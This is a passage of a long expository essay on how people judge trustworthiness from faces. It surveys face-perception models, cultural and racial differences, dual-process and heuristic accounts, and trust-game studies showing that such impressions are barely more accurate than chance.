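To test the model, Oosterhof and Todorov made seven versions of each of twenty new faces, ranging from very untrustworthy to very trustworthy, and showed them to new raters. The ratings followed the model's predictions, but people were better at distinguishing between untrustworthy-looking faces than between trustworthy-looking ones. Physical changes of equal size affected the ratings more at the untrustworthy end of the scale, and the ratings levelled off at the trustworthy end.

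The two dimensions also account for how threatening a face looks. Someone is a threat if they mean harm and can do it, so a threatening face should look both untrustworthy and dominant. Ratings of threat correlated −0.65 with trustworthiness and 0.68 with dominance. Oosterhof and Todorov also built a separate model from the threat ratings, and it changed a face in almost the same way as making the face less trustworthy and more dominant by equal amounts.

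### Whether the two dimensions hold elsewhere

Researchers had developed and tested this model mainly in Western countries. *To which world regions does the valence-dominance model of social perception apply?* (Jones et al., 2021) repeated the rating study with 11,570 participants in 41 countries, grouped into 11 world regions. Valence and dominance appeared across the regions when the researchers analysed the ratings as Oosterhof and Todorov had done, but the regions differed much more when they used a method that allows the dimensions to correlate.

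The first result is weaker support than it seems. If people anywhere think that attractive faces also look kind, clever and responsible, a method that captures as much variation as possible in one component will probably find a general good-or-bad component there. So the evidence is fairly strong that people everywhere judge faces partly as good or bad overall, but much weaker that their judgements reduce to the same two independent dimensions.

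The number of dimensions may also depend on whose faces people judge. In a study that Over and Cook describe, British and Chinese participants judged White British faces along the same three dimensions: approachability, youthful attractiveness and capability. For Chinese faces, the Chinese participants' ratings had more dimensions than the British participants' ratings, which suggests that the Chinese participants made finer distinctions among those faces.

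### Neutral faces that resemble expressions

Oosterhof and Todorov used their model to exaggerate the features that make a face look trustworthy or untrustworthy. They showed the original and exaggerated faces to nineteen adults in a shopping mall, who could call each one neutral or choose one of six emotions. The adults called the original faces neutral, the most untrustworthy versions angry and the trustworthy versions happy. This link between trustworthiness and emotion was not built into the model, since the 300 faces behind it all had neutral expressions.

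Oosterhof and Todorov explain the result as overgeneralisation. People are quick to notice a scowl because it is a useful warning about what someone may do next. If a man's mouth turns down at the corners when his face is at rest, observers respond to him a little as they would to a scowl, and mistake the shape of his mouth for a sign of his character. Kurt Hugenberg, a psychologist at Indiana University, says that some faces are structurally "smilier" and others sterner.

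Although the exaggerated faces were far from ordinary, the shoppers called the moderately untrustworthy versions neutral. But a second group, who rated the same faces on a nine-point scale from angry to happy, rated them as happier the more trustworthy they became. A face may seem a little hostile or friendly even if it resembles an expression too faintly for anyone to name the emotion. Attractiveness does not fully explain the effect. According to Chicago Booth, Todorov and other colleagues removed attractiveness from their computer-generated faces and found that happier or more approachable-seeming faces still looked more trustworthy.

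Over and Cook accept that people respond to such resemblances but doubt that "overgeneralisation" is the right word. An observer who sees one photograph of a stranger cannot tell whether she is smiling or her mouth always turns up at the corners. Smiles are more common than mouths of that shape, so he reasonably sees a smile. If her mouth does always turn up, then on their view he has read an expression in the normal way and is wrong about this face.

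### Babyish faces

A baby-faced adult has a round face, large eyes, high eyebrows and a small nose and chin. Over and Cook note that observers in many cultures think such people naive, and observers often find them trustworthy as well. The usual explanation is the babyface overgeneralisation hypothesis, which the psychologist Leslie Zebrowitz developed. Babies really are weak and naive, and adults who recognised this and cared for them had more surviving descendants. On this hypothesis, the response is innate, and adults who happen to have babyish features set it off by mistake. (Designers can give robots such features deliberately.)

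In Oosterhof and Todorov's model, faces became more babyish as they became more trustworthy or less dominant. When the researchers covered the eyes, nose and mouth, leaving little more than the outline, babyishness still varied with dominance but no longer with trustworthiness, so its link with trustworthiness seems to depend on the covered features. For example, a larger gap between the eyes and the eyebrows makes a face look both younger and more trustworthy. But the larger gap also makes the face look less angry, since people lower their eyebrows when they scowl, so it is hard to say whether the face seems more trustworthy because it looks younger or because it looks less angry.

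The effect may not be universal. Zebrowitz and colleagues compared American students with the Tsimane, a culturally isolated people in Bolivia. As Over and Cook report, the American students thought baby-faced men looked warmer, but babyishness did not affect any of the Tsimane participants' ratings. The forty American faces in the study included ten very babyish ones and ten that were not babyish, so the Tsimane had plenty of opportunity to respond to the difference. They rated sociability, which is close to trustworthiness, but not trustworthiness itself.

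Over and Cook think that people may have evolved a general liking for round shapes, rather than an inborn association between baby-faced features and good character. People also prefer cars, watches and even rectangles with soft, rounded features, though none of these has a character to judge. If this liking leads people to interpret a baby-faced man's ambiguous behaviour kindly, they may learn to associate faces like his with good character.

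### Typical faces

Faces also look more trustworthy when they are typical of the faces an observer usually sees. Sofer and colleagues showed Israeli and Japanese participants faces that ranged from typically Japanese to typically Israeli. According to Over and Cook, each group rated the faces typical of its own country as more trustworthy. The conference abstract *Pretty Faces Look Like Us* reports that 52 Korean participants, who saw each face for 200 milliseconds, rated Korean men as more trustworthy than Japanese or Chinese men.

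Zebrowitz again gives an evolutionary explanation for why people distrust unusual faces. Some genetic and developmental conditions affect the shape of the face, and she argues that people instinctively attribute poor health and weak social skills to anyone whose features slightly resemble these effects. This might explain a general dislike of odd-looking faces, but not why Israelis and Japanese disagree about which faces to trust. Familiarity could explain the disagreement, since the faces people see as typical depend on whom they have met. So could loyalty to their own group, if participants recognised where the faces came from.

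### Brain responses

Most studies of how the brain responds to faces have focused on the amygdala, a region below the cortex that is important in learning what to fear. In one experiment, researchers showed people in a brain scanner real and computer-generated faces for about 30 milliseconds each, with a masking image after each face. Another group had already rated how trustworthy the faces looked. According to PsyPost, those raters agreed strongly, and the faces designed to look trustworthy had higher inner eyebrows and more pronounced cheekbones. Activity in parts of the amygdala varied with how trustworthy the faces looked, although Time reports that the people in the scanner had no chance to process them consciously.

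Time goes further than the data when it presents this as evidence that the brain judges people before it registers who they are. A response can vary with a face's appearance without being a judgement about the person, and this one may not even be specific to trustworthiness. Oosterhof and Todorov suspect that the amygdala responds to valence in general, in which case an unattractive face might have much the same effect as a dishonest-looking one.

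Todorov, Said and colleagues, in *Task-invariant Brain Responses to the Social Value of Faces*, scanned 44 people across two experiments while they looked at faces from the two-dimensional model. Some decided whether to approach or avoid each person, while others only had to notice when a face appeared twice in a row. In both tasks, activity in several regions of the cortex varied with the valence of the face. This is good evidence that people evaluate faces even when their task doesn't require it.

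### Innate or learned?

Brain scans cannot show whether these impressions are evolved or learned. Some researchers have taken activity in particular brain regions as a sign of an evolved mechanism, but Over and Cook reply that reading also depends on a particular region, even though everyone has to learn to read.

An impression can form quickly without being an evolved response. People who wear glasses look more intelligent to others, and this happens after 100 milliseconds and even when observers are told to ignore the glasses. Glasses are far too recent for people to have evolved a response to them.

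Nativists hold that at least some connections between facial features and traits are innate. The psychologist Mark Schaller compares the mechanism to a smoke detector: missing a dangerous person does far more harm than avoiding a harmless one, so evolution should favour a mechanism that gives many false alarms. This explains why people might distrust a face on weak evidence, but the face must still provide some evidence. A facial feature with a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally common in trustworthy and untrustworthy people, would not help anyone avoid cheats. Some nativists reply that facial cues may have been informative in ancestral times, even if they no longer are.

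Over and Cook argue that people learn to connect facial features with character traits. A child who has a kind teacher may expect kindness from other people with similar faces. Personal experience alone would give everyone different impressions, because everyone meets different people. Over and Cook explain the agreement between observers by the stories and pictures they share. Villains in films are often bald or scarred, for example, and children who watch the same films learn the same false association. The associations people learn first are also hard to unlearn, which would explain why adults keep them.

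People can learn to trust or distrust a face because it resembles faces they have seen before. Verosky and Todorov paired some faces with good deeds, such as giving a balloon to a child who had lost hers, and others with bad ones, such as stealing from relatives. Participants then judged new faces that resembled the first set to be more trustworthy than new faces that resembled the second. In another experiment, children aged five to seven saw neutral faces between pictures of other children who were either smiling or afraid. They later placed more trust in strangers who resembled the faces shown between smiling children than in those who resembled the faces shown between frightened ones. Neither experiment shows that people form their everyday impressions this way.

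The age at which impressions appear is better evidence of whether they are learned. American three-year-olds already tend to agree with adults about which of two faces looks nicer, but a review of ten studies with 1,325 children found that children do not reach adult levels of consistency until they are between 10 and 13. Three-year-olds could also have learned what a nice face looks like from picture books. Infants are a stronger test because they have had less time to learn, and Jessen and Grossmann found that seven-month-olds in Germany preferred to look at faces that adults rate as trustworthy.

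Over and Cook object that studies like this one confuse fixed features, such as the nose or the distance between the eyes, with expressions, such as a smile or a tilt of the head. The infants saw computer-generated faces that were supposed to differ only in fixed features, but when Over, Cook and two colleagues showed the same faces to adults, the adults thought the trustworthy ones looked happier and the untrustworthy ones angrier. Infants respond to expressions by five months, so they may just have liked the smiles. In a Japanese study that fits this explanation, infants preferred trustworthy faces only among those that looked dominant, and the difference in apparent expression was much weaker among the less dominant faces.

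The same confusion could inflate agreement between cultures. People around the world interpret expressions in broadly similar ways, so they will agree about photographs in which some people smile and others scowl, even if they judge facial features such as noses differently. Researchers who have looked for differences between cultures have found some. When Walker and colleagues altered faces to look more or less trustworthy to Western observers, Asian observers could tell the two versions apart, but less reliably. Scott and colleagues studied twelve societies and found that people in the more urban ones connected masculine faces with aggression more strongly. Urbanisation accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation between societies. Over and Cook take this as support for their account, since city dwellers see more films and illustrated stories. But twelve societies is a small sample,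 and cities differ from villages in many other ways.

Over and Cook suggest separating the two kinds of cue by showing each person with several expressions, or by having everyone smile, because people rarely mistake a smile for another emotion.

Their objection weakens the evidence for innate impressions, but it also leaves less for their own theory to explain. They accept that responses to expressions depend more on innate factors. If a face looks untrustworthy mainly because it seems slightly angry, as Oosterhof and Todorov's results suggest, then films and picture books may contribute little to that impression. Learning more convincingly explains the effects of glasses and of which faces are typical where someone lives.

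### How much observers differ

Researchers usually report that observers agree about faces, but this often describes averages. When 29 people rated Oosterhof and Todorov's 300 computer-generated faces for trustworthiness, the reliability of their average rating was 0.81. This means that the averages from two such groups should correlate at about 0.81. Reliability increases with the number of raters, according to a standard formula:

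reliability = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between any two of them. With 29 raters and a reliability of 0.81, r is about 0.13. Two raters would hardly have agreed about which faces to trust, although the group's average was quite stable. For dominance, with 25 raters and a reliability of 0.92, r is about 0.32.

The low figure partly reflects noise, since people do not give the same face the same rating every time. People would probably agree more about photographs of real people, which vary more than neutral computer-generated faces. But some of the disagreement is a matter of personal taste. For example, people tend to trust strangers whose faces resemble their own, so different people trust different faces. Over and Cook report growing evidence that researchers have underestimated how much impressions differ between observers.

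A model built from average ratings can therefore predict a crowd's response to a face much better than it can predict one lender's.

### Race

Oosterhof and Todorov set their software to generate only European faces, to keep racial stereotypes from influencing the ratings. Their results therefore don't establish whether the resemblance to anger and happiness matters for other faces. Klein, Lakshmi and colleagues (2026), in *Race Distorts How Faces Seem (Un)trustworthy*, built separate models from ratings of White, Black and East Asian computer-generated faces. They used the models to make new male faces look more or less trustworthy, and asked other participants what expressions they saw.

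Untrustworthy-looking White faces resembled angry expressions, as in the earlier work. Untrustworthy-looking Black faces resembled fearful and surprised expressions, and East Asian ones resembled several negative expressions. People raise their eyebrows in both fear and surprise. A larger gap below the eyebrows made Oosterhof and Todorov's European faces look more trustworthy, but it might make a Black man look less trustworthy. Klein and colleagues' finding is about whole expressions, however, not eyebrows. Between 64 and 72 per cent of their participants were White, so the results mostly describe how White people see these faces.

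Prejudice also affects which facial features people see as trustworthy. In *Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness*, Hutchings and colleagues (2024) built a separate model of each participant's ratings. The participants were American college students; 206 rated White faces in one study, and 386 rated blends of Black and White faces in another. In both studies, students who were more prejudiced against Black people, or had less contact with other groups, were more inclined to treat typically White features as signs of trustworthiness. A prejudiced observer may therefore trust some White people more than others because they look more typically White.

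Explicit ratings of trustworthiness can hide racial bias. In *Explicit And Implicit Perceptions Of Facial Trustworthiness*, a thesis that reports four experiments, White participants rated Black faces as more trustworthy than White ones when asked directly, but associated Black faces with untrustworthiness on implicit tasks. They may have adjusted their explicit ratings to avoid seeming prejudiced, or the two kinds of task may measure different things.

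## Fast judgement, feeling and the heuristic explanation

People form an impression of a stranger's face in a fraction of a second, often without meaning to. The best-known explanation of how such an impression can settle a decision comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). His dual-process account divides thinking into System 1, which is fast and automatic (reading a word on a billboard), and System 2, which is slow and deliberate (filling in a tax form).

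Kahneman draws on face research for his idea of basic assessments, which are judgements people make continually without being asked. According to the LitCharts study guide to *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, these include how dominant and how trustworthy someone is, and biology has equipped people to judge both quickly. Dominance and trustworthiness are also Oosterhof and Todorov's two dimensions. Over and Cook would dispute the biological claim, but the rest of Kahneman's explanation requires only that people judge faces automatically.

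### Answering an easier question

Kahneman argues that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one instead, usually without noticing. He calls this substitution. Suppose a woman asks a man she has never met to lend her $200. To work out whether she will repay him, he would need to know how she has handled earlier loans, what she earns and what else she owes, and he knows none of it. But he already has an impression of her face, formed before he started thinking about the loan. If she looks trustworthy to him, he concludes that she will repay it.

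This requires the lender to turn a feeling about the borrower into an estimate, which people find surprisingly easy. A mildly pleasant impression becomes "she'll probably repay", and a very pleasant one becomes "she's bound to". Kahneman calls this intensity matching. If asked what he had done, the lender would say that he had judged her reliability.

Substitution can also make him too confident. He is sure how her face strikes him, so he may feel just as sure that she will repay. To doubt it, he would have to keep two incompatible ideas of her in mind, and Kahneman points out that this takes effort. People usually think of only one interpretation and never realise there was another.

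The same process can fill in traits that nobody has observed. In one of Kahneman's examples, you meet a woman called Joan at a party and find her easy to talk to. Later, somebody suggests asking her to give to a charity. You know almost nothing about her generosity, but you like her and you like generous people, so you are inclined to think she is generous. Believing this makes you like her more. Psychologists call this the halo effect.

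Substituting an easier question can work. A parent who wonders whether a child is ill may feel the child's forehead to check whether it is hot, and this works well enough because sick children are often hot. The lender's substitution works only if people with pleasant faces repay more often.

### Faces and elections

Kahneman's main example of judging by faces is a 2005 study in which Todorov and three colleagues at Princeton showed participants photographs of the winner and the runner-up in elections to the US Congress and asked which looked more competent. If participants recognised either candidate, the researchers discarded their answer for that race. The candidate who looked more competent to most participants had won 71.6 per cent of 95 Senate races and 66.8 per cent of 600 House races, where guessing would be right half the time. In a version where 40 participants saw each pair of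 faces for only one second, their choices still matched the winner in 67.6 per cent of the Senate races.

The study measured perceived competence rather than trustworthiness, but for the 2002 Senate races the researchers also collected ratings of other traits. Ratings of competence, intelligence and leadership together correlated 0.58 with the difference in votes, while ratings of honesty and trustworthiness correlated −0.09, which is indistinguishable from zero. With only about thirty races, the study could have missed a weak link with trustworthiness. Still, the result suggests that people don't simply choose the face they like best. A lender, who mainly wants honesty, might respond to a different aspect of the same face, but an election study can't establish that.

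The best evidence of substitution comes from another part of the study, in which people saw the candidates' faces and said whom they would vote for. These hypothetical votes correlated 0.83 with another group's judgements of competence, so people who saw only a face seem to have answered "who looks competent?" instead of "who should hold office?". The hypothetical votes also correlated 0.46 with the real ones, but this fell to 0.01 once the researchers controlled for perceived competence. Real voters also know the candidates' parties and policies, and their votes correlated less strongly with perceived competence, at 0.56.

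It is less clear how many votes the faces changed. The political scientists Matthew Atkinson, Ryan Enos and Seth Hill found in 2009 that parties tend to run more competent-looking challengers in closer races, so looks would correlate somewhat with votes even if no voter cared about faces. After allowing for this, they estimated that a Senate challenger's face made a difference of about four percentage points among independent voters and less among partisans. The effect would not have changed the winner in any of the 99 Senate elections they examined.

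### Liking and mood

Often the easier question is whether we like something. The psychologist Paul Slovic calls this the affect heuristic, in which people let their liking or disliking guide their judgement with little deliberation. In an experiment by Melissa Finucane, Slovic and two colleagues, people who read that a technology had large benefits then rated its risks as lower, although they had learned nothing about them. Someone who likes a borrower's face might similarly underestimate the risk of default.

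Unlike the lender's liking for the borrower, his mood may have nothing to do with her. In *Feeling and Believing*, Dunn and Schweitzer (2005) asked 120 people at a railway station to write about the happiest, saddest or angriest time of their lives. In what looked like a separate survey, participants then rated a colleague or acquaintance on ten items, such as how likely that person was to repay a $40 loan. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 5.78 after happy memories, 5.06 after sad ones and 4.05 after angry ones. None of the essays clearly involved the person the writer later rated.

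Sadness and anger are both unpleasant, so unpleasantness alone can't explain the difference between them. Dunn and Schweitzer argue that people carry anger over more easily to a judgement about somebody else because anger is usually about what somebody else has done. A further experiment with 161 people supported this. Gratitude, which is also about other people, produced an average rating of 5.74, and anger produced 4.47. Pride and guilt, which are about oneself, produced almost identical ratings of 5.12 and 5.07, although pride is pleasant and guilt is not.

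The effect depended on people not noticing where their feelings came from. In a laboratory version, students watched an interview with another student, followed by either a comedian or a scene of teenagers harassing an Amish man. They rated the interviewee at 5.44 on average after the comedian and 4.87 after the harassment. When an on-screen message pointed out that short film clips can influence people's emotions, the averages were 5.39 and 5.33. Students who saw the message after the upsetting film were about as angry as those who saw the film without it, but their anger no longer affected what they thought of the interviewee.

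Familiarity also limited the effect of emotion. In the last experiment, students rated someone at their university. If they did not know the person well, ratings averaged 4.45 after anger, 5.06 after a neutral task and 5.77 after gratitude. If they knew the person well, the emotion made no significant difference. Dunn and Schweitzer suggest that people recall an existing opinion of a close friend but have to form one of an acquaintance on the spot.

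A mood like this has a likelihood ratio of 1, because a lender who has just quarrelled with his neighbour is equally angry whether the next borrower is honest or a swindler. He would do better to wait, or at least remind himself of the quarrel, before deciding.

These experiments used ratings, with no money at stake. *The influence of emotion on trust*, a later study that used the trust game, confirms that negative emotions can lower trust but finds that they don't always. Emotions are also hard to isolate because, the study warns, the usual methods of producing one tend to produce others. In Dunn and Schweitzer's own data, for example, people who had written about anger also reported more sadness than people who had written about happiness.

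Other irrelevant bodily states may affect judgements of trustworthiness. *Can I Trust You?* (Marsh, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which people judged faces to be less trustworthy when the faces appeared in time with the contractions of the viewers' own hearts.

### Trust as a feeling

Karen Jones argues that trust is an affective attitude, meaning that it is partly a feeling. In a 1996 paper, she described it as optimism about another person's goodwill and competence, combined with the expectation that this person will be "favorably moved by the thought that [we are] counting on her" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This optimism is less a belief than a way of seeing someone. It affects what the truster notices about her and how he interprets it, much as a frightened person notices exits and hears footsteps.

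Jones's view explains why people can't start trusting someone just because it would be useful, and why trust tends to survive contrary evidence. It is less able to explain trust that involves no noticeable feeling. For example, a patient may trust a surgeon she finds cold and think only about the surgeon's results. Jones could reply that optimism needn't feel warm, but the less feeling it involves, the harder it is to distinguish from a belief that things will go well.

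Jones later gave up part of her account because of problems with the word "goodwill". If it means friendliness, people can trust without expecting it, and if it means any positive motive, it explains very little. This problem concerns what the truster is optimistic about, so trust could still be an affective attitude.

If Jones is right, it makes no sense to tell people to keep their feelings out of trust. They should ask instead what their feelings are responding to. Warmth towards a friend who has helped you for years is a response to what she has done. If you feel warmly towards a stranger because you have just watched a comedian, you aren't responding to anything about the stranger. A warm response to a stranger's face is harder to classify. It is a response to something about her, but whether that is connected with her honesty is an empirical question, which Jones's theory isn't meant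 to answer.

Fell and Bruza (2022), in *Proto-trust and trust attribution*, give feeling an even larger role. They propose that all trust begins with a general sense of how safe one's surroundings are, which they call proto-trust. When people have to decide whether to trust a particular person, they attribute this general sense to that person. On this theory, the effect of a good mood on how much someone trusts a stranger is part of how people ordinarily come to trust.

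They predicted that asking people to give reasons for a first impression would strengthen it, because finding reasons makes people more confident in what they already feel. In an experiment with 270 people, these prompts affected how much judgements of faces changed between a quick response and a considered one. This suggests that explaining an impression can alter it. The experiment did not vary the surroundings, so it is not evidence that the impression began as a feeling about them.

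### Does fast mean emotional, and emotional mean unreliable?

Impressions of faces are fast, but this doesn't show that they are emotional, or that they are unreliable because they are emotional. Many fast judgements involve no emotion. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* gives answering 2 + 2 and understanding simple sentences as examples of automatic thinking. Todorov, Olivola and colleagues (2015) think impressions from faces have more to do with perception than with thinking, which would make seeing a trustworthy face more like seeing a tall man than like being in a good mood.

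The psychologists David Melnikoff and John Bargh raised a more general objection in 2018. Dual-process accounts usually assume that System 1 is fast, unintentional, effortless, unconscious and hard to control, and that System 2 is the opposite. Melnikoff and Bargh argue that there is no good evidence that these properties go together. A skilled typist, for example, types intentionally but with almost no effort. If they are right, each property of a face judgement needs its own test. People judge faces without intending to, but this doesn't show that the judgement takes no effort, so Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues tested separately whether a demanding memory task interferes with it.

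Kahneman has a partial answer, since he says that the two systems are fictions, which he uses because people find it easier to think about agents with traits than about mechanisms. He therefore does not have to find the systems in the brain. But a fiction can still mislead, because anyone who assigns a judgement to System 1 because it was quick will be inclined to assume, without checking, that it was also effortless and biased.

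The second step, from emotional to unreliable, fails because emotions can track real features of a situation, as the growling dog illustrates. If a woman feels uneasy about a colleague because he has let her down several times, her unease reflects his record, even if she can't remember the occasions.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that fast judgements can also be accurate. He defines a heuristic as a rule that deliberately ignores part of the information, and holds that it is rational if it fits the environment in which people use it. He and Daniel Goldstein asked students in Chicago and Munich whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two thirds of the Chicago students and all of the Munich students correctly chose San Diego. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, and they guessed that the city they recognised was the larger one. This works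 because people hear more about large cities than about small ones.

Another of his rules, take-the-best, compares two options on the most informative cue and ignores the others unless there is a tie. A lender choosing between two borrowers might ask whether each has repaid a previous loan. If only one has, he lends to her without considering anything else. Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested this rule on twenty sets of real data, such as house prices and school dropout rates. It predicted new cases correctly 71 per cent of the time, against 68 per cent for multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the cues together. Regression did better on the data used to set it up, but some of the patterns it found there were due to chance.

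Take-the-best is quick and unemotional, and it need not involve the borrower's face. But its success depends on using the most informative cue first. Someone who starts with the face because he sees it first may not be using the most informative cue. Gigerenzer's argument therefore supports judging trustworthiness from faces only if faces are informative in the setting where people rely on them.

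Kahneman agrees with more of this than his long public dispute with Gigerenzer might suggest. He writes that jumping to conclusions is efficient if the conclusions are probably right, an occasional mistake is acceptable and the jump saves much time and effort. Lending $20 in a supermarket queue easily meets the last two conditions, but lending one's savings doesn't. They disagree more seriously about explanation. Gigerenzer complains that labels such as "representativeness", one of Kahneman's best-known heuristics, are so vague that they can explain almost any result afterwards. The same complaint applies to substitution unless the researcher says in advance which easy question people will answer. It doesn't apply to the election study, because the researchers measured judgements of competence separately and found that they predicted the hypothetical votes.

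### Are people gullible by default?

Kahneman describes System 1 as gullible, relying partly on work by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert. Gilbert proposed that people have to believe a statement, at least for a moment, to understand it, and that rejecting it takes further effort. In his experiment, participants read meaningless claims such as "a dinca is a flame", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Those who did a second task at the same time later remembered many of the false claims as true.

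By contrast, the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and six colleagues argue in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010) that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. These mechanisms check whether a claim is plausible and whether its source is competent and well-meaning. Their argument is partly evolutionary. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain so much by lying that listening would no longer be worthwhile. They compare trust to walking along a crowded pavement. Pedestrians don't expect anyone to bump into them, but they loosely watch the people around them and pay more attention if somebody is walking carelessly.

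They also question whether Gilbert's result applies outside the laboratory, since participants had no reason to care what a "dinca" is. Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Todorov found that people did not tend to remember false statements as true when learning that a statement was false told them something useful. Children also seem to judge sources by their record from an early age. By about four, they would rather learn new words from a speaker who has named familiar objects correctly than from one who has named them wrongly.

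This makes it unlikely that quick trust is trust without any checking. But a fast check can be a poor one. If people judge whether a stranger means well partly from her face, that part of the check is no better than the evidence faces provide. Vigilance also varies with a person's state of mind. Marsh and colleagues report that people who feel trusting rely more on stereotypes when they compare others, so people may be less careful when they feel at ease.

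### Whether slower is better

The psychologist Wim De Neys argues that people can have sound intuitions as well as biased ones, so fast judgements do not always need deliberation to correct them. According to many dual-process theories, some correct answers are available only to someone who stops to think. To test this, De Neys and his colleagues gave people reasoning problems and made them answer at once, with a second task to keep them busy, before letting them reconsider. Many of those who ended up with the correct answer had already given it the first time. De Neys also concludes that people start to deliberate when their intuitions conflict.

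A lender who has been cheated before may think of asking for references as quickly as he notices a pleasant smile. If both occur to him, the conflict gives him a reason to stop and think. If he notices only the smile, he may not think it over at all, or he may use his reasoning to justify lending to someone he already likes.

Careful thought also doesn't help someone who starts from a false theory. Charles Darwin recalled in his autobiography that he nearly lost his place on the *Beagle* because of the shape of his nose. The captain, Robert FitzRoy, had studied the work of Johann Kaspar Lavater, an eighteenth-century writer who claimed that facial features reveal character. FitzRoy deliberately applied this theory to Darwin, and doubted that anyone with such a nose had enough energy and determination for the voyage.

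## How accurate impressions from faces are

FitzRoy's wrong guess about Darwin is only one case, so it doesn't show that faces are useless as evidence. To test whether strangers can judge trustworthiness from faces, researchers need people whose conduct they already know. They usually photograph players in a trust game or something similar, show the photographs to strangers, and compare the strangers' judgements with what the players did.

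### The case for accuracy

*The Modular Nature of Trustworthiness Detection* (Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz, 2012) provides some of the best-known evidence that people can recognise a trustworthy stranger. Participants saw photographs of people who had either returned money in a trust game or kept it, and decided whether to send them money. They sent it more often to those who had returned it.

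The 2013 paper reports five trust game studies. In the first, more intelligent participants were no better than others at judging whom to trust. In the second, participants also did a demanding memory task. This should have made them less accurate if they were judging by deliberate reasoning, but it didn't. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that detection is effortless and modular, meaning roughly that it runs by itself, whatever else the mind is doing.

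People can judge a face effortlessly and still be wrong. In the 2016 experiments of *Cognitive Load Does Not Affect the Behavioral and Cognitive Foundations of Social Cooperation*, participants invested more with trustworthy-looking partners, and keeping their minds busy did not change that. Those experiments tested whether people rely on faces, which they do under almost any conditions. The memory task in the trust game tested whether people were right.

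Participants in the third study were less accurate when the pictures included hair and clothing. Bonnefon and colleagues attribute this to the extra details encouraging conscious judgement. Yet when participants could choose, most preferred the pictures with these details.

The effect is small. In this and similar studies, people are right about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, according to *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?* (Jaeger, Oud and colleagues, 2022).

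Judging trustworthiness accurately from a face also seems to take a little time. In *Split-second trustworthiness detection from faces in an economic game* (2017), Bonnefon, De Neys and Hopfensitz varied how long participants saw each picture. Decisions were still better than chance after 100 milliseconds but not after 33. Ratings made after 33 milliseconds already partly match unhurried ratings, so people may form an impression of a face before they can form an accurate one. Alternatively, a small effect may have become too small to detect.

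Little, Jones and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy in discrimination of self-reported cooperators using static facial information*, asked people how they would play a prisoner's dilemma, then blended the faces of those most likely to cooperate into one composite and the faces of those least likely into another. Observers thought the cooperators' composite looked more cooperative, and their ratings of individual faces were also more accurate than chance. Men with more masculine faces said they would cooperate less, but this did not hold for women. The study's main weakness is that it measured what people said they would do rather than what they did. Someone who wants to seem agreeable might claim to be cooperative and also put on a pleasant face for the camera.

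Other researchers have looked for accuracy and not found it. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, Rule, Krendl and colleagues found that observers judged the faces of corporate criminals no less trustworthy than those of a comparison group. The type of photograph also affected whether a person looked trustworthy.

Even the positive results are inconsistent about when people are accurate. Bonnefon and colleagues found accuracy only when they had cropped out everything but the face, and it was higher for women's faces. Arnaud Tognetti and colleagues found accuracy for men's faces but not women's, using pictures that included hair. Each result could be correct for its own photographs, but together they look more like chance variation than a general ability.

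### Choosing the photographs

Several of the positive studies used the same photographs, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. The split-second experiments and a 2015 study of adolescents also deliberately used the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

Selecting faces that earlier observers judged correctly can make impressions seem accurate when they are not. Suppose that six of twelve receivers look honest to nearly everyone and six do not, and that half of each group are honest. Observers will be right about six of the twelve, which is no better than chance. If a researcher then shows only those six faces to new observers who share the same impressions, they will be right almost every time, although looks and conduct were unrelated in the original twelve. The split-second study is still evidence of how quickly people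 form the impression they act on, but not of how often such impressions are right about strangers in general.

This objection doesn't apply to the original 2013 experiments, but newer evidence counts against those too. Hopfensitz, who worked on them, also co-wrote *Detecting trustworthiness in strangers* with Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and colleagues. They showed neutral portraits to 357 participants in Paris, Lyon and Nice and asked them to predict how the people pictured had behaved in a game played for real money. According to SKEMA Business School's *Can we tell whether a stranger is trustworthy* (2026), average accuracy was close to 50 per cent. Participants still continued to treat the faces as useful information.

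Participants judged some portraits correctly more often than others. This would happen if they shared the same impressions and those impressions were unrelated to conduct. Nearly everyone would then be right about an honest-looking person who was honest and wrong about one who was dishonest.

### The Zurich experiments

Jaeger and colleagues wanted new faces, real payoffs and a way to measure evidence that there was no effect. They first recruited people at the University of Zurich to play five rounds of a trust game. In each round, both players had 12 Swiss francs and the sender could pass on 10, which the experimenters tripled. Receivers decided how much of the 30 francs to return before they knew whether the sender had sent anything. The researchers measured each receiver's trustworthiness as the average amount they returned over the five rounds.

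The experimenters photographed the players with neutral expressions against a plain background and cropped the pictures to an oval around the face. After removing those who did not consent and one who was much older than the others, they had 31 receivers, 14 of them women. The receivers returned 6.78 francs on average, less than the 10 francs a sender needed to break even, and nine never returned anything.

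Then 131 other students played one round with each of the 31 receivers, seeing only a photograph of each. The experimenters chose one round at random and paid both players according to their decisions.

Of these senders, 75 saw altered photographs. The experimenters had used prototypes from Oosterhof and Todorov's model to move the shape of each face 30 per cent of the way towards a trustworthy-looking or an untrustworthy-looking one. Each sender saw only one version of each receiver. The odds of receiving the money were 2.70 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to 73 per cent. Since both versions showed the same person, who had returned the same amounts, only the face could have caused the difference.

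The other 56 senders saw the original photographs. They too sent money more often to people whose faces they rated as trustworthy, but they were barely more likely to send it to receivers who had actually returned more. A receiver who had returned one standard deviation more than another had 1.05 times the odds of being sent the money. That would raise a 50 per cent chance to 51 per cent, and the true effect could easily be zero.

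A conventional statistical test can't show that there is no effect, so Jaeger and colleagues also calculated a Bayes factor, a likelihood ratio that divides the probability of the data under one hypothesis by their probability under another. The data were 34.5 times as probable if conduct made no difference to whom senders trusted as if it did.

The senders' earnings support the same conclusion. Jaeger and colleagues compared these earnings with what the senders would have earned by following three simple rules, counting only the 10 francs at stake in each round.

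| Strategy over 31 rounds | Earnings in francs |
|---|---|
| Always send | 210 |
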